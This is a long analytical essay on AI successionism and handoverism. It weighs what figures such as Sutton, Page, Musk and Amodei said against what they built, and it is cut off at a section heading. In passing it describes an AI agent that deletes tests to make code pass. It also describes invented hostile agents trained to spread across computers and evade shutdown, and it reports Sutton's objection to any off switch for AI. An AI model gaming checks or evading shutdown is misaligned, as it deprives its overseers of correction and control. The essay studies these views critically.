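# Professed successionism and the building of hostile AI

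## What successionism is and what acting on it would mean

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, good or even required for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence, even if humans die out. A small number of AI researchers, company founders and writers publicly profess it, and some of them build AI for a living. The practical question is whether someone who holds this view would deliberately build an AI hostile to humanity, or would talk about succession in public but still follow the same safety rules at work as everyone else.

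The idea is decades old. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines humanity's "progeny" and "mind children", in a passage that Kulveit (2025) quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI through rewards), holds that people should not resist succession to AI. Google's co-founder Larry Page once accused Elon Musk of favouring humans over digital life, according to a New York Times account that Soares and Yudkowsky reproduce in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch gave the view its name. In November 2026 the name "handoverism" began to circulate for a milder view, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, defines as the idea that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to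 AI. Handoverists usually picture a benevolent AI caring for living humans.

The answer matters because most work on AI safety treats the danger as the technical problem of reliably making a very capable AI do what people intend. Solving that problem would not protect people from a developer who wants humanity displaced, because he would either leave the method out or use it to make the AI serve his own purpose. How much this should worry anyone depends on how many such developers exist and what they have the resources to build. Overreacting would also do harm, since a government that treats every provocative remark as a plot will direct its attention to people who are only talking and lead others to keep quiet.

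### Unaligned AI and hostile AI

Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, but a system that could run both a law office and a chemistry laboratory would come close. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best humans.

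Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what its developers or humanity intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a faulty program pass its tests. An aligned agent fixes the program. If the agent instead deletes the tests, it follows the wording of the request but defeats its purpose, a result nobody involved wanted.

Unaligned AI is AI whose goals nobody has successfully fitted to human interests, through accident, neglect or choice. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a machine that pursues only paperclips. *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one that kills all humans and turns the rest of the galaxy into paperclips, without being conscious or making any art. Nobody in such a story has to intend harm. Soares makes the same point with a parable that he and Yudkowsky reprint. Some engineers chat about whether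 an AI's values would be too simple while they turn up the computing power of a program that predicts text. One of them is reassured, because he values complexity. The program becomes superintelligent, burns humanity for fuel and fills the universe with complex puppet shows that no conscious being watches. The engineers meant well but were careless. The parable should trouble successionists in particular, because the AI that replaces humanity may have nothing they would consider worth the exchange.

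Humanity could lose control even if no AI tried to take power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. As machines outcompete people in labour, decision-making and companionship, that need goes away, and those who resist replacing people lose out to those who do not. The argument is a forecast from incentives, so it shows how this could happen but not how likely it is. It also means that humans losing control would be poor evidence, by itself, that anyone had planned it.

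Hostile AI is AI that someone deliberately builds to displace or destroy humanity, or to escape human control regardless of what happens to people. For example, a programmer has built hostile AI if he trains an agent to spread across other people's computers and resist deletion, and does not care what it does afterwards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks as common risk categories. Hostile AI doesn't fit neatly into any one of these. A person intends the harm, as in misuse, but once the system is loose it can act without anyone commanding it, as in misalignment. It may still be perfectly aligned with its builder, since it does what he wanted.

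### How much the belief asks of a believer

Some definitions of successionism require stronger beliefs than others. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes the Vox writer Sigal Samuel, who describes successionists as people who think it wrong "to keep the machines down, or even to align them with human values". Anyone who believes that has a reason to stop doing alignment work, but someone who merely finds succession acceptable does not. That person can run every safety test their employer asks for without contradicting their beliefs.

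Kulveit points to a related conflation of two claims in successionist arguments. The first is that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable. The second is that the successions likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Only the second gives anyone a motive to hurry, since the first is compatible with centuries of delay.

Torres has a different complaint, that the word obscures other people who look forward to the end of the human species. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley want humans to become posthuman by merging with machines or uploading their minds, and reject handing the world to AIs made from scratch. Torres expects biological humans to die out in either case. That may be right about the outcome, but the two groups would build very different AIs. Someone who hopes to upload their mind needs an AI that does what they ask, and a hostile AI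 would ruin that plan.

### A scale of acts

"Acting on successionism" can mean anything from giving a lecture to attempting mass murder. The table ranks the possibilities, using only invented cases.

| Step | Kind of act | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Speech | A professor says on a podcast that machines deserve to inherit the Earth, then goes home to mark essays. |
| 1 | Advocacy or funding | An investor who shares the professor's view pays for conferences that promote it. |
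| 2 | Capability work under ordinary safety practice | A believer at a large AI company makes its models better at reasoning. The company tests and monitors them as it does all its models. |
| 3 | Refusing or neglecting alignment because of the belief | A founder closes his safety team, explaining that humans have no right to shape a superior mind. |
| 4 | Building AI meant to escape human control, with human survival left to it | A small group releases an agent it has trained to support itself and evade shutdown. The members hope it will be kind. |
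| 5 | Building AI meant to destroy humanity | A programmer trains a system with the stated aim that no human should survive it. |

Ordinary safety practice, in step 2, means the testing, training, monitoring and release rules that AI developers commonly apply. Hostile AI begins at step 4. Control at that step means what Chin and colleagues define as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is broader than having an off switch. They point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, so the agent in the invented case would not have to rule anyone to cause that loss.

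Step 3 covers only people who act because of the belief. A company that skips its safety tests to beat a rival to market may create the same hazard as the founder in the table, but it does so out of greed or hurry rather than successionism. To place someone on step 3, an observer needs some reason to think that person would have acted differently without the belief.

The scale ranks purposes, so a higher step does not always mean greater danger. A leading laboratory at step 2 could do far more damage by mistake than an amateur at step 5 could on purpose, if the amateur's system barely works.

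Few people would dispute that steps 4 and 5 count as acting on successionism, or that step 0 is only talk. The main dispute is over step 2. Some critics hold that capability work is itself the act, because if ordinary safety practice cannot control a superintelligence, a believer at an AI company need only do his job for the succession to come about. But people with quite different hopes do the same job. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expects AI to rule humanity permanently, says he would prefer otherwise, and fears even more that everyone might die. He sounds resigned but goes on building, and an observer would have trouble telling him from a convinced successionist by his work.

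It is also uncertain whether the belief leads people to the work or the work leads them to the belief. Kulveit suggests that people who advance AI feel a strain between knowing the arguments that it could end in catastrophe and wanting to think of themselves as good, and that a doctrine in which replacing humanity is heroic or inevitable relieves that strain. If successionism usually takes hold this way, persuading a believer to give it up might not change his work. Kulveit proposes this mechanism without data on actual believers, and a reader commented on the essay that a very similar story could explain belief in AI safety. Even if the work comes first, the doctrine could still do harm, because it gives a person who is already building AI a reason to care less about what goes wrong.

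### When talk carries information

Anyone trying to place a person on this scale has to rely mostly on what that person says. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, such statements are called cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe them as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs" and show that they can still have value.

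In their example, a company, Rayco, wants to give Sally one of two jobs, and only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If her ability is high and she gets the demanding job, she gains 2 and Rayco gains 1. If it is low and she gets the undemanding job, she gains 1 and Rayco gains 3. A mismatch gives both of them nothing. Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her, because a lie would get her a job that gains her nothing. If Sally instead gained 2 from the demanding job whatever her ability, she would always say her ability was high, and Rayco would learn nothing from her answer. If Rayco thought high and low ability equally likely, it would expect to gain 0.5 from giving her the demanding job and 1.5 from giving her the undemanding one, so it would give her the undemanding job even when her ability was high.

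Between these extremes lie cases where the speaker wants to exaggerate only somewhat. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a speaker can still convey something, provided he is vague. He divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that these equilibria exist, and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

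A small worked illustration shows why vagueness helps. Let Sally's ability *t* lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. She would most like Rayco to believe it is *t* + *b*, and she is worse off the further Rayco's guess lies from that, on either side. She says "low" if her ability is under some border *x* and "high" otherwise. Rayco guesses the middle of the interval it hears about, which is *x*/2 for "low" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "high". At the border Sally must be indifferent between the two words, so the belief she wants there, *x* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two guesses:

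*x* + *b* = (1 + 2*x*)/4, and therefore *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

If *b* is 0.1, "low" covers abilities under 0.3 and "high" covers the rest. Sally would sometimes like to exaggerate slightly, but the only exaggeration available is too big to be worth it. When *b* reaches 1/4, the border drops to zero, so only one word remains and talk conveys nothing. How much a listener can learn depends on how closely the speaker's interests match his own.

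Messages that take no effort to send can inform strangers in real markets. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) studied millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Any seller can type a round number, but it works as a sign of impatience because a seller who can wait does not want the lower offers.

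Statements about one's own plans need a further check. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants people to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm off to Eatery 2" is both when the speaker wants her friend to join her there for dinner. A founder might tell an interviewer that he would gladly build humanity's replacement without planning to, because saying so earns attention and makes his product sound powerful. Being believed gives him no new reason to do it. Someone who had started building hostile AI would want to hide it from his employer, his suppliers and the police. Public remarks are therefore a poor way to identify dangerous people, and silence doesn't show that someone is harmless. Private talk among people who share the aim deserves more weight, because someone looking for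 accomplices has good reason to tell them the truth.

The founder need not be lying, either. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, and a person can sincerely welcome succession without intending to bring it about.

### Why a costly act tells more

*Meaningful Talk* (Streb and Torrens, 2011) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on the contrast between words and deeds: "Talk can be cheap, when moves are not." Troops who burn the bridges behind them, for example, show the enemy that they will not retreat, because they no longer can. But a sacrifice distinguishes the people an observer wants to identify from those he wants to rule out only if it is smaller for the first group.

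Michael Spence's model of education in *Signaling, Screening, and Information* makes this exact. Employers can see education but not productivity. For one group of workers, *e* years of education cost *c*₁*e* dollars, and for the other they cost *c*₂*e*, with *c*₂ smaller than *c*₁. If employers pay a premium *W* to anyone with at least *e*\* years, the second group will study that long and the first will not whenever *c*₂*e*\* < *W* < *c*₁*e*\*. For example, if a year of education costs the first group $10,000 and the second $5,000, and the premium is $30,000, any requirement between three and six years separates the groups. If a year cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them.

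This is why an observer can learn so little about motives from step 2. A career in AI takes years of effort, but it rewards the successionist and his worried colleague alike. By contrast, a founder who closes his safety team on principle loses customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators, and someone without the belief would seldom accept those losses and then give such a reason for them. A professed successionist who pays for alignment work that he could have skipped unnoticed gives real evidence that he wants AI kept under control. But if the law or his customers require that work, he would pay for it even if he privately hoped for humanity's end.

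## Sorting what people say about AI replacing humanity

People use much the same words about AI replacing humanity to express very different attitudes. Someone who says "the machines will take over" may dread it or be eager for it. Before asking whether anyone acts on such a remark, an observer has to establish whether the speaker actually made it, what attitude it expresses, and what conditions he attached.

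### How to read a statement

One useful test is to imagine how the speaker would react to firm news that AI will never replace humanity.

| Kind of statement | Invented remark | Reaction to the news |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "Machines will be running the world by 2060." | Surprise, perhaps pleasant and perhaps not |
| Resignation | "I wish they wouldn't, but it's too late to stop them." | Relief |
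| Acceptance | "If they replace us, that's fine." | A shrug |
| Preference | "I hope they replace us." | Disappointment |
| Claimed duty | "We owe it to the universe to build our replacements." | A sense that humanity has failed in its task |

Only a preference or a claimed duty gives someone a reason to bring succession about. A person who merely accepts it has one less reason to prevent it, which could still matter if preventing it is their job. The LessWrong post *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* defines a successionist as someone who finds it acceptable for advanced AI to destroy human civilisation, a much weaker requirement than Sigal Samuel's in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

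Statements can also be sorted by the conditions attached to them. A speaker may welcome a successor only if it is conscious, or morally better than people, or if it gains power through law and trade instead of force. Anyone who seriously means such a condition should be horrified by a paperclip maximizer. Some conditions are far more demanding than others. As *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* points out, an AI might destroy humanity yet lack what it needs to flourish afterwards, and then progress would stop.

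The observer should also check where a statement comes from. A post under the speaker's own name is better evidence than a rival's recollection of what the speaker said at a party. For interviews, it helps to know the question, because the interviewer may have raised the subject of extinction by asking about a hypothetical.

### What the best-known speakers said

Richard Sutton's remarks to the Wall Street Journal show how much a condition can matter. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports the rest of his answer, that humanity's end "would be OK" if humans really were "holding the universe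 back from being the best universe that it could".

That is conditional acceptance, in reply to a scenario the interviewer had raised. Sutton did not claim that humans are holding the universe back, and he called them its most interesting part at present. The headline on Landymore's article drops the condition and promotes acceptance to hope. ("Secretly" is also an odd word for something a man tells a national newspaper.)

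Sutton's objection to controlling AI deserves more attention than the line about DNA, because he attached no such condition to it. He compared building AI to having a child and asked whether a parent would want a button for switching off a child who misbehaved. If he also believes, as Truthdig reported, that people should not resist succession, his view is close to a claimed duty, but the duty is to stand aside and doesn't require anyone to build anything hostile.

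Hans Moravec had used the family comparison decades earlier, when he called future machines humanity's "mind children". The phrase is too short to classify, because parents generally hope their children will outlive them without wanting to be murdered by them.

Larry Page's view is known only through other people. According to Landymore, Page called digital life a "natural and desirable" stage in the evolution of the cosmos. "Natural" makes this partly a forecast, but "desirable" makes it a preference, and the reported words include no condition. Landymore took them from the Wall Street Journal, which took them from *Life 3.0*, where the MIT professor Max Tegmark recalled Page's argument with Elon Musk. Musk, the other well-known witness, later became Page's business rival. Landymore places the argument at a birthday party for Musk in 2015. Vox gives the same year, which is probably right,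 though neither Landymore's account nor Vox's is first-hand. Page probably did express a preference for digital life, but what he would have said about an unconscious or cruel successor is unknown.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a 2022 movement that wants advanced AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not care whether minds are biological or run on silicon. In Vox, Samuel writes that the movement wants speed "even at the expense of humanity", but that is her summary. In the sentence she quotes, Verdon accepts the replacement of humans. He wants speed and more intelligence in the universe, and nothing in the sentence suggests that he would be disappointed if humans flourished too.

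Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher and entrepreneur, goes further by stating a preference. He uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI that humans should *want* to take their place. In an interview that Landymore quotes, he said that "opposable thumbs" would not remain the home of all moral value until the end of the universe. But he sets a demanding condition for being "worthy". He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch carrying it, and he asks whether people shouldn't let AI take over if it can spread the flame further. By that standard, an AI that killed everyone and felt nothing would be the worst possible result. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so a sincere believer could wrongly think the condition had been met.

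The writer Ginevra Lily Davis comes closest to claiming that humans have a duty to bring about their replacement. In her essay "The Silicon Man", which Teslo quotes, she proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and calls humans an intermediary step, "a bootloader, if you will". A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. This is a claim about what humans are for, which is not quite an instruction to hasten their replacement.

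Musk used the same metaphor on 5 October 2026, when he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and some of the replies. The AI critic Gary Marcus took it to mean that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Musk in AI, understood him to be claiming that people are building "a successor species". Others read Musk more mildly. Teslo thinks he has come to accept succession, and Parekh classes him as "resigned".

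"Resigned" seems too weak for Musk, who calls the outcome a great success. Marcus's reading is too strong, because Musk did not mention what would happen to humans. The bootloader metaphor doesn't settle the question either, since a real bootloader stays on the machine after it has done its work. The post is evidence that Musk wants superintelligence to spread, but it doesn't show whether he cares if people are still around.

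Musk has predicted for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". By Parekh's account, he feared that outcome in 2015 and accepts it now. His forecast stayed the same while his attitude changed, so nobody could have inferred his attitude from the forecast.

### The New York symposium

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox sent Samuel, on condition that she name only the keynote speakers she quoted. She found people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

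A researcher from one of the major AI companies told Samuel over drinks that it would be all right if humans did not survive. He reasoned that AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it."

This is acceptance, and Samuel heard it firsthand. It is more worrying than Sutton's because the researcher required only that the AI had learned from human writing, not that it be conscious or kind. Every large language model already meets that standard, so his reasoning, taken literally, would let him accept extinction caused by a careless successor to today's chatbots. But "on the cosmic level" is the sort of phrase people use to console themselves about something they would hate to see up close. He also said it cheerfully, over cocktails, to a journalist who could not name him. Anonymity makes both candour and showing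 off safer, and it stops outsiders from comparing what he said with his work.

The guest list is weaker evidence than the conversation. Carson attended and disagreed, and Samuel found that not everyone there identified as a successionist. Some were transhumanists, who want to change the human species through technology but keep some version of it going. Staff from three AI companies attended, which shows that the idea has an audience inside the industry, but because Faggella chose whom to invite, their attendance doesn't show how large that audience is.

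### The dispute over handoverism

In November and December 2026 the public argument was mostly about handoverism. The essayist Scott Alexander, whom Parekh summarises, had distinguished it from successionism in October. A successionist thinks AI should rule even if that means trampling on human interests, while a handoverist puts human interests first but thinks that putting aligned AIs in charge may serve them best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

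The two views therefore lead to different work. A handoverist's plan fails if the AI is misaligned or hostile, so he has as much reason as anyone to test and correct the AI he intends to trust. A successionist may not need alignment, depending on the conditions he places on succession.

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, is a borderline case. He wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and he thinks this would be much better than keeping humans in control. He has not proposed replacing anyone. But if such an AI concluded that humans should be replaced by something better, people who had followed his advice would find it hard to refuse.

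The most quoted number in the dispute comes from Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer. According to Parekh, she estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she published, and Parekh says she spent those first weeks talking to people in and around the companies. Her figure seems to be an impression from those conversations, not a result from a sample. "Some version" covers both people who welcome rule by a benevolent AI and people who accept it to avoid something worse. The figure presumably includes the resigned employee she met.

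Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the same estimate as the share of the community that "supports handover", although the estimate also included people who were resigned to it. Parekh's own definition makes this mistake easy, because the phrase humanity "will, or should" hand over control combines a forecast with a recommendation.

Connor Williams had been arguing since October that handoverism is mainstream among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded and staffed AI safety. On 19 November, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) accused the movement of being too open to handing AI the future. Six days later, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios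 that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also described an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that pictured a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dean Ball told her that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, but added: "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

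Mills supported her account of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, with his own past remarks. In February 2026 he told the New York Times that when lives or safety depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which is a preference about one class of tasks. In November 2024 he said that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". This was a forecast about research laboratories, where he expected AIs to take the place of the professor who supervises graduate students. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) repeats the remark without mentioning laboratories, and a reader could easily take it for a vision of government that Amodei hopes to see. Mills also records him saying that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where humans decide worse.

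Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

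Anthropic had listed on the stock market a week earlier, and handing society to AI is not a popular idea, so Amodei had good reason to deny the charge whether or not it was true. Rival executives also had good reason to spread it. His record from before the row is therefore better evidence than the denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) looked for contradictions and judged the denial consistent with what Amodei has always said in public. The closest he found to an exception was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubted had been fully approved.

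Williams was not persuaded, and in his reply of 5 December he called support for handover a "reasonable inference" from Amodei's writing and pointed to "much more explicit statements" by other Anthropic leaders. Those statements are evidence about the people who made them, and perhaps about the company's culture, but they are weaker evidence about Amodei himself. Some may also be forecasts rather than endorsements. For example, Parekh lists the co-founder Tom Brown as someone who "expects" a handoff. Mowshowitz notes that Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the idea.

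Two other criticisms do not depend on knowing Amodei's private views. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that a truly democratic process would begin by asking the public whether anyone should build such AI, a decision Amodei has already made. Mowshowitz argues that the companies know people do not want a handover but have no better plan, short of not building superintelligence at all. If he is right, someone can sincerely oppose a handover and still spend a career bringing it closer. The dispute does not, however, identify anyone who wants to build hostile AI. Mills's sources spoke of handing over authority *safely*, and even Williams accuses Amodei of wanting an AI to run the world, not of wanting it to kill people.

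### Does the label miss other people who want humanity replaced?

Émile Torres's complaint about the label is based on a two-step programme that Torres attributes to Silicon Valley: create or become a posthuman species, then let that species replace humanity. Torres calls support for only the first step the coexistence view. Torres thinks this view is hopeless because ordinary humans would not last long in a world run by posthumans, where they would be useless and would use up resources that the posthumans wanted.

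The examples are less convincing than the argument. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and has signed up with a company that would preserve his brain for digitising, so he seems to want to go on living. Amodei has written that uploaded minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", and that they carry risks. This forecast is cautious but somewhat hopeful, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Torres links such remarks to extinction by adding a prediction that Altman and Amodei may not share. If they don't share it, they may be naive about what they are building, but they are not wishing for the end of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a better example, since Torres quotes him asking whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to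 keep, although even this is a question rather than a claim.

Still, a biologist who sat across the table from Samuel at the New York symposium is a good example of what the objection describes. He wanted humans to merge with AI. He proposed to have AI work out the best way to do it and then to "take it off the leash", so that it would control its own evolution and humanity's. Vox reports that he expected only a select group of people to make it through. Most definitions of a successionist would exclude him, because he hopes that some people will be part of what comes next. Yet he wants an AI that nobody controls, and he accepts that it will leave most people behind.

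The objection is partly right. An observer who listens only for people praising AI as humanity's heir would miss the biologist, and someone who wants to merge with machines may not want to control them. But widening the category to everyone who hopes for uploading or longer life would include many people who simply want to survive. It is more useful to ask transhumanists what should happen to people who decline the upgrade, and whether anyone should be able to stop the AI.

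### How many people hold these views

Informed observers have different impressions of how common successionism is. In the Wall Street Journal essay that Landymore summarises, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a longtime critic of Silicon Valley, says that believers are few but hold positions of great influence. Teslo also thinks successionism is uncommon, though she has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them. But Samuel says it is "not a fringe view". The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at leading AI companies at length and off the record, and Qureshi lists the wish to build a worthy successor among the motives she encountered, along with optimism about humanity and a belief that the technology is inevitable. This confirms that the motive exists but does not show how common it is.

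The large surveys of researchers measured expectations, not preferences. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half put the probability at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A researcher who answers 50 percent may be campaigning against AI or looking forward to the result. "Disempowerment" is also ambiguous, because some people would not apply the word to a future in which a successor species carried on human values.

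RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey by a British research programme that asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" About 3 percent of the 3,718 responses concerned existential risk. Most researchers who didn't mention extinction probably consider it unlikely or find other problems more urgent, so it would be a mistake to read the other 97 percent of responses as approval.

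The evidence on what the public thinks of handover is better. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll that asked a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies present as success. Sixty-eight percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 percent took a negative view of an AI-run future, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. These results bear on handoverism because the scenarios assumed that people survive. Someone who dislikes AI government very probably dislikes extinction more, but these questions did not cover it.

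None of these figures gives a sound estimate of how many researchers or members of the public are successionists. If the view is rare, it would be hard to get a sound estimate even by asking people directly. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of researchers hold the view and all of them admit it, while 3 percent of the other researchers answer yes because they misread the question or are joking. In a survey of 1,000 researchers, 10 believers and about 30 others would say yes. The survey would show 4 percent support, but three in four of those people would not hold the view.

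## Comparing the words with what the speakers built

The best-known people who welcome or accept succession have spent their careers on warehouse robots, learning algorithms, a search engine, computer chips and conferences. None is publicly known to have built AI meant to escape human control or harm people. The closest case was a Californian church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to create an AI god, which closed without producing any AI. The table shows the highest step on the scale of acts that each man's public record supports up to late 2026.

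| Person | What he built or funded | What he said or did about safety | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | Robot navigation; driverless warehouse vehicles | Wanted laws to make robot companies treat people well | 2 |
| Richard Sutton | Basic methods of reinforcement learning; research on agents that keep learning | Argues against controlling AI | 2 |
| Larry Page | Google, including its purchase of the AI company DeepMind | Accepted DeepMind's safety terms; reportedly scorned worry about extinction | 2 |
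| Anthony Levandowski | Driverless vehicles; the Way of the Future church | Hoped for a peaceful handover to a grateful AI | 2 for the vehicles, 1 for the church |
| Guillaume Verdon | Extropic, a chip company | Opposes slowing AI down | 2 |
| Dan Faggella | A market research firm; events on the worthy successor | Calls for international governance of AGI | 1 |

An observer can tell little about motives from step 2, so the better evidence is how each man treated safety when he had a choice.

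### Moravec and Sutton

Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) relays a list by Torres that includes Moravec among the Silicon Valley figures whose thinking leaves little room for the human species. Moravec's own machines were modest. At Carnegie Mellon University he worked on getting robots to move around without hitting things, and in the 1980s he and Alberto Elfes developed a method called the evidence grid. The robot divides the space around it into small cells and keeps the odds that each one is occupied. It multiplies those odds by how much more likely each new sensor reading is if the cell is full than if it is empty. For example, if a cell starts at even odds and the robot takes two readings that are each three times as likely if the cell is full, the odds become nine to one, a probability of 90 percent, and the robot steers around the cell.

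In 2003 Moravec co-founded Seegrid, which sells driverless vehicles that carry goods around warehouses and factories. He expected robots to outgrow humanity eventually, but in his 1999 book *Robot* he wanted laws requiring robot companies to be "nice", which suggests he cared what happened to people.

Sutton's work has had far more influence on modern AI, because the leading companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning. One of his main contributions, from the 1980s, is temporal-difference learning, in which a program improves its predictions by comparing each one with the next. If *V*(*s*) is the total reward the program expects from situation *s*, and it then receives a reward *r* and finds itself in situation *s*′, it adjusts its estimate by

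*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

Here *α* sets how fast the agent learns and *γ* sets how much it discounts later rewards. Suppose the agent expected a total reward of 10, received 2 and now expects 9 more. Without discounting, the new total is 11, which is 1 more than it predicted, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises its estimate to 10.1. The rule doesn't determine what earns a reward. A company can use reinforcement learning to make a model better at writing software and to make it refuse to help with a bioweapon. Sutton's best-known work is therefore useful both to people who want to control AI and to people who don't.

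Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) identifies Richard Sutton as a former senior scientist at Google DeepMind and quotes his warning that AI "could displace us from existence". DeepMind closed its Edmonton office, where he worked, in 2023. Later that year he joined Keen Technologies, a start-up that the games programmer John Carmack founded to build AGI. He remains a professor at the University of Alberta, where he, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski published the Alberta Plan in 2022. This research programme lays out twelve steps towards agents that learn throughout their lives. None of the steps is about keeping such an agent under control. The twelfth is to use one to increase a person's abilities, which would be a strange goal for someone who wanted people gone soon.

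Sutton's plan leaves out control, which is consistent with his stated objection to controlling AI. But many academic AI research plans leave out safety, and most were written by people with no such objection. The omission is therefore weak evidence that his belief caused it, and weak grounds for placing him on step 3. The evidence would be stronger if Keen had dropped a safeguard on his advice, but there is no report that it did. As Landymore points out, Sutton doesn't design the big companies' models or make their decisions. His argument against control could still persuade someone who does, and making that argument, which counts as advocacy on the scale, is probably the most consequential thing he has done about succession.

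### Page and the DeepMind purchase

Larry Page had more power to act than anyone else in the table. Jacobin reports that he dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". He was Google's chief executive in January 2014, when the company bought DeepMind, then probably the most ambitious AGI laboratory in the world, for a reported $650 million.

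According to press accounts, DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google on the condition that Google not use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board oversee it. Google never published a list of the board's members, and by most accounts the board met only once, in 2015. DeepMind then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

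Page's acceptance of the terms is weak evidence of his beliefs, because Facebook had also wanted DeepMind and agreeing to a board was an easy way to win the deal. The board's failure is weak evidence too, since a company with no philosophical views may dislike letting outsiders supervise an expensive purchase. Telling the motives apart would require knowing what Page said inside Google when the board lapsed, and no account of that has become public.

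Page's inaction since then is better evidence. He stepped down as chief executive of Google's parent company in 2019, but he and his co-founder Sergey Brin still hold a majority of the shareholder votes. Google DeepMind now has a written safety policy that, as Chin and colleagues note, covers the risk of models undermining human control. If Page thought such worries sentimental and felt strongly about it, he could try to have the policy scrapped. Nothing suggests that he has tried, though he may think the policy harmless or not worth a fight with regulators.

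Page's remarks did have one traceable effect. Elon Musk says he helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, partly because of Page's indifference to human survival. OpenAI then did as much as any company to speed up the race to AGI.

### The church that meant to build a god

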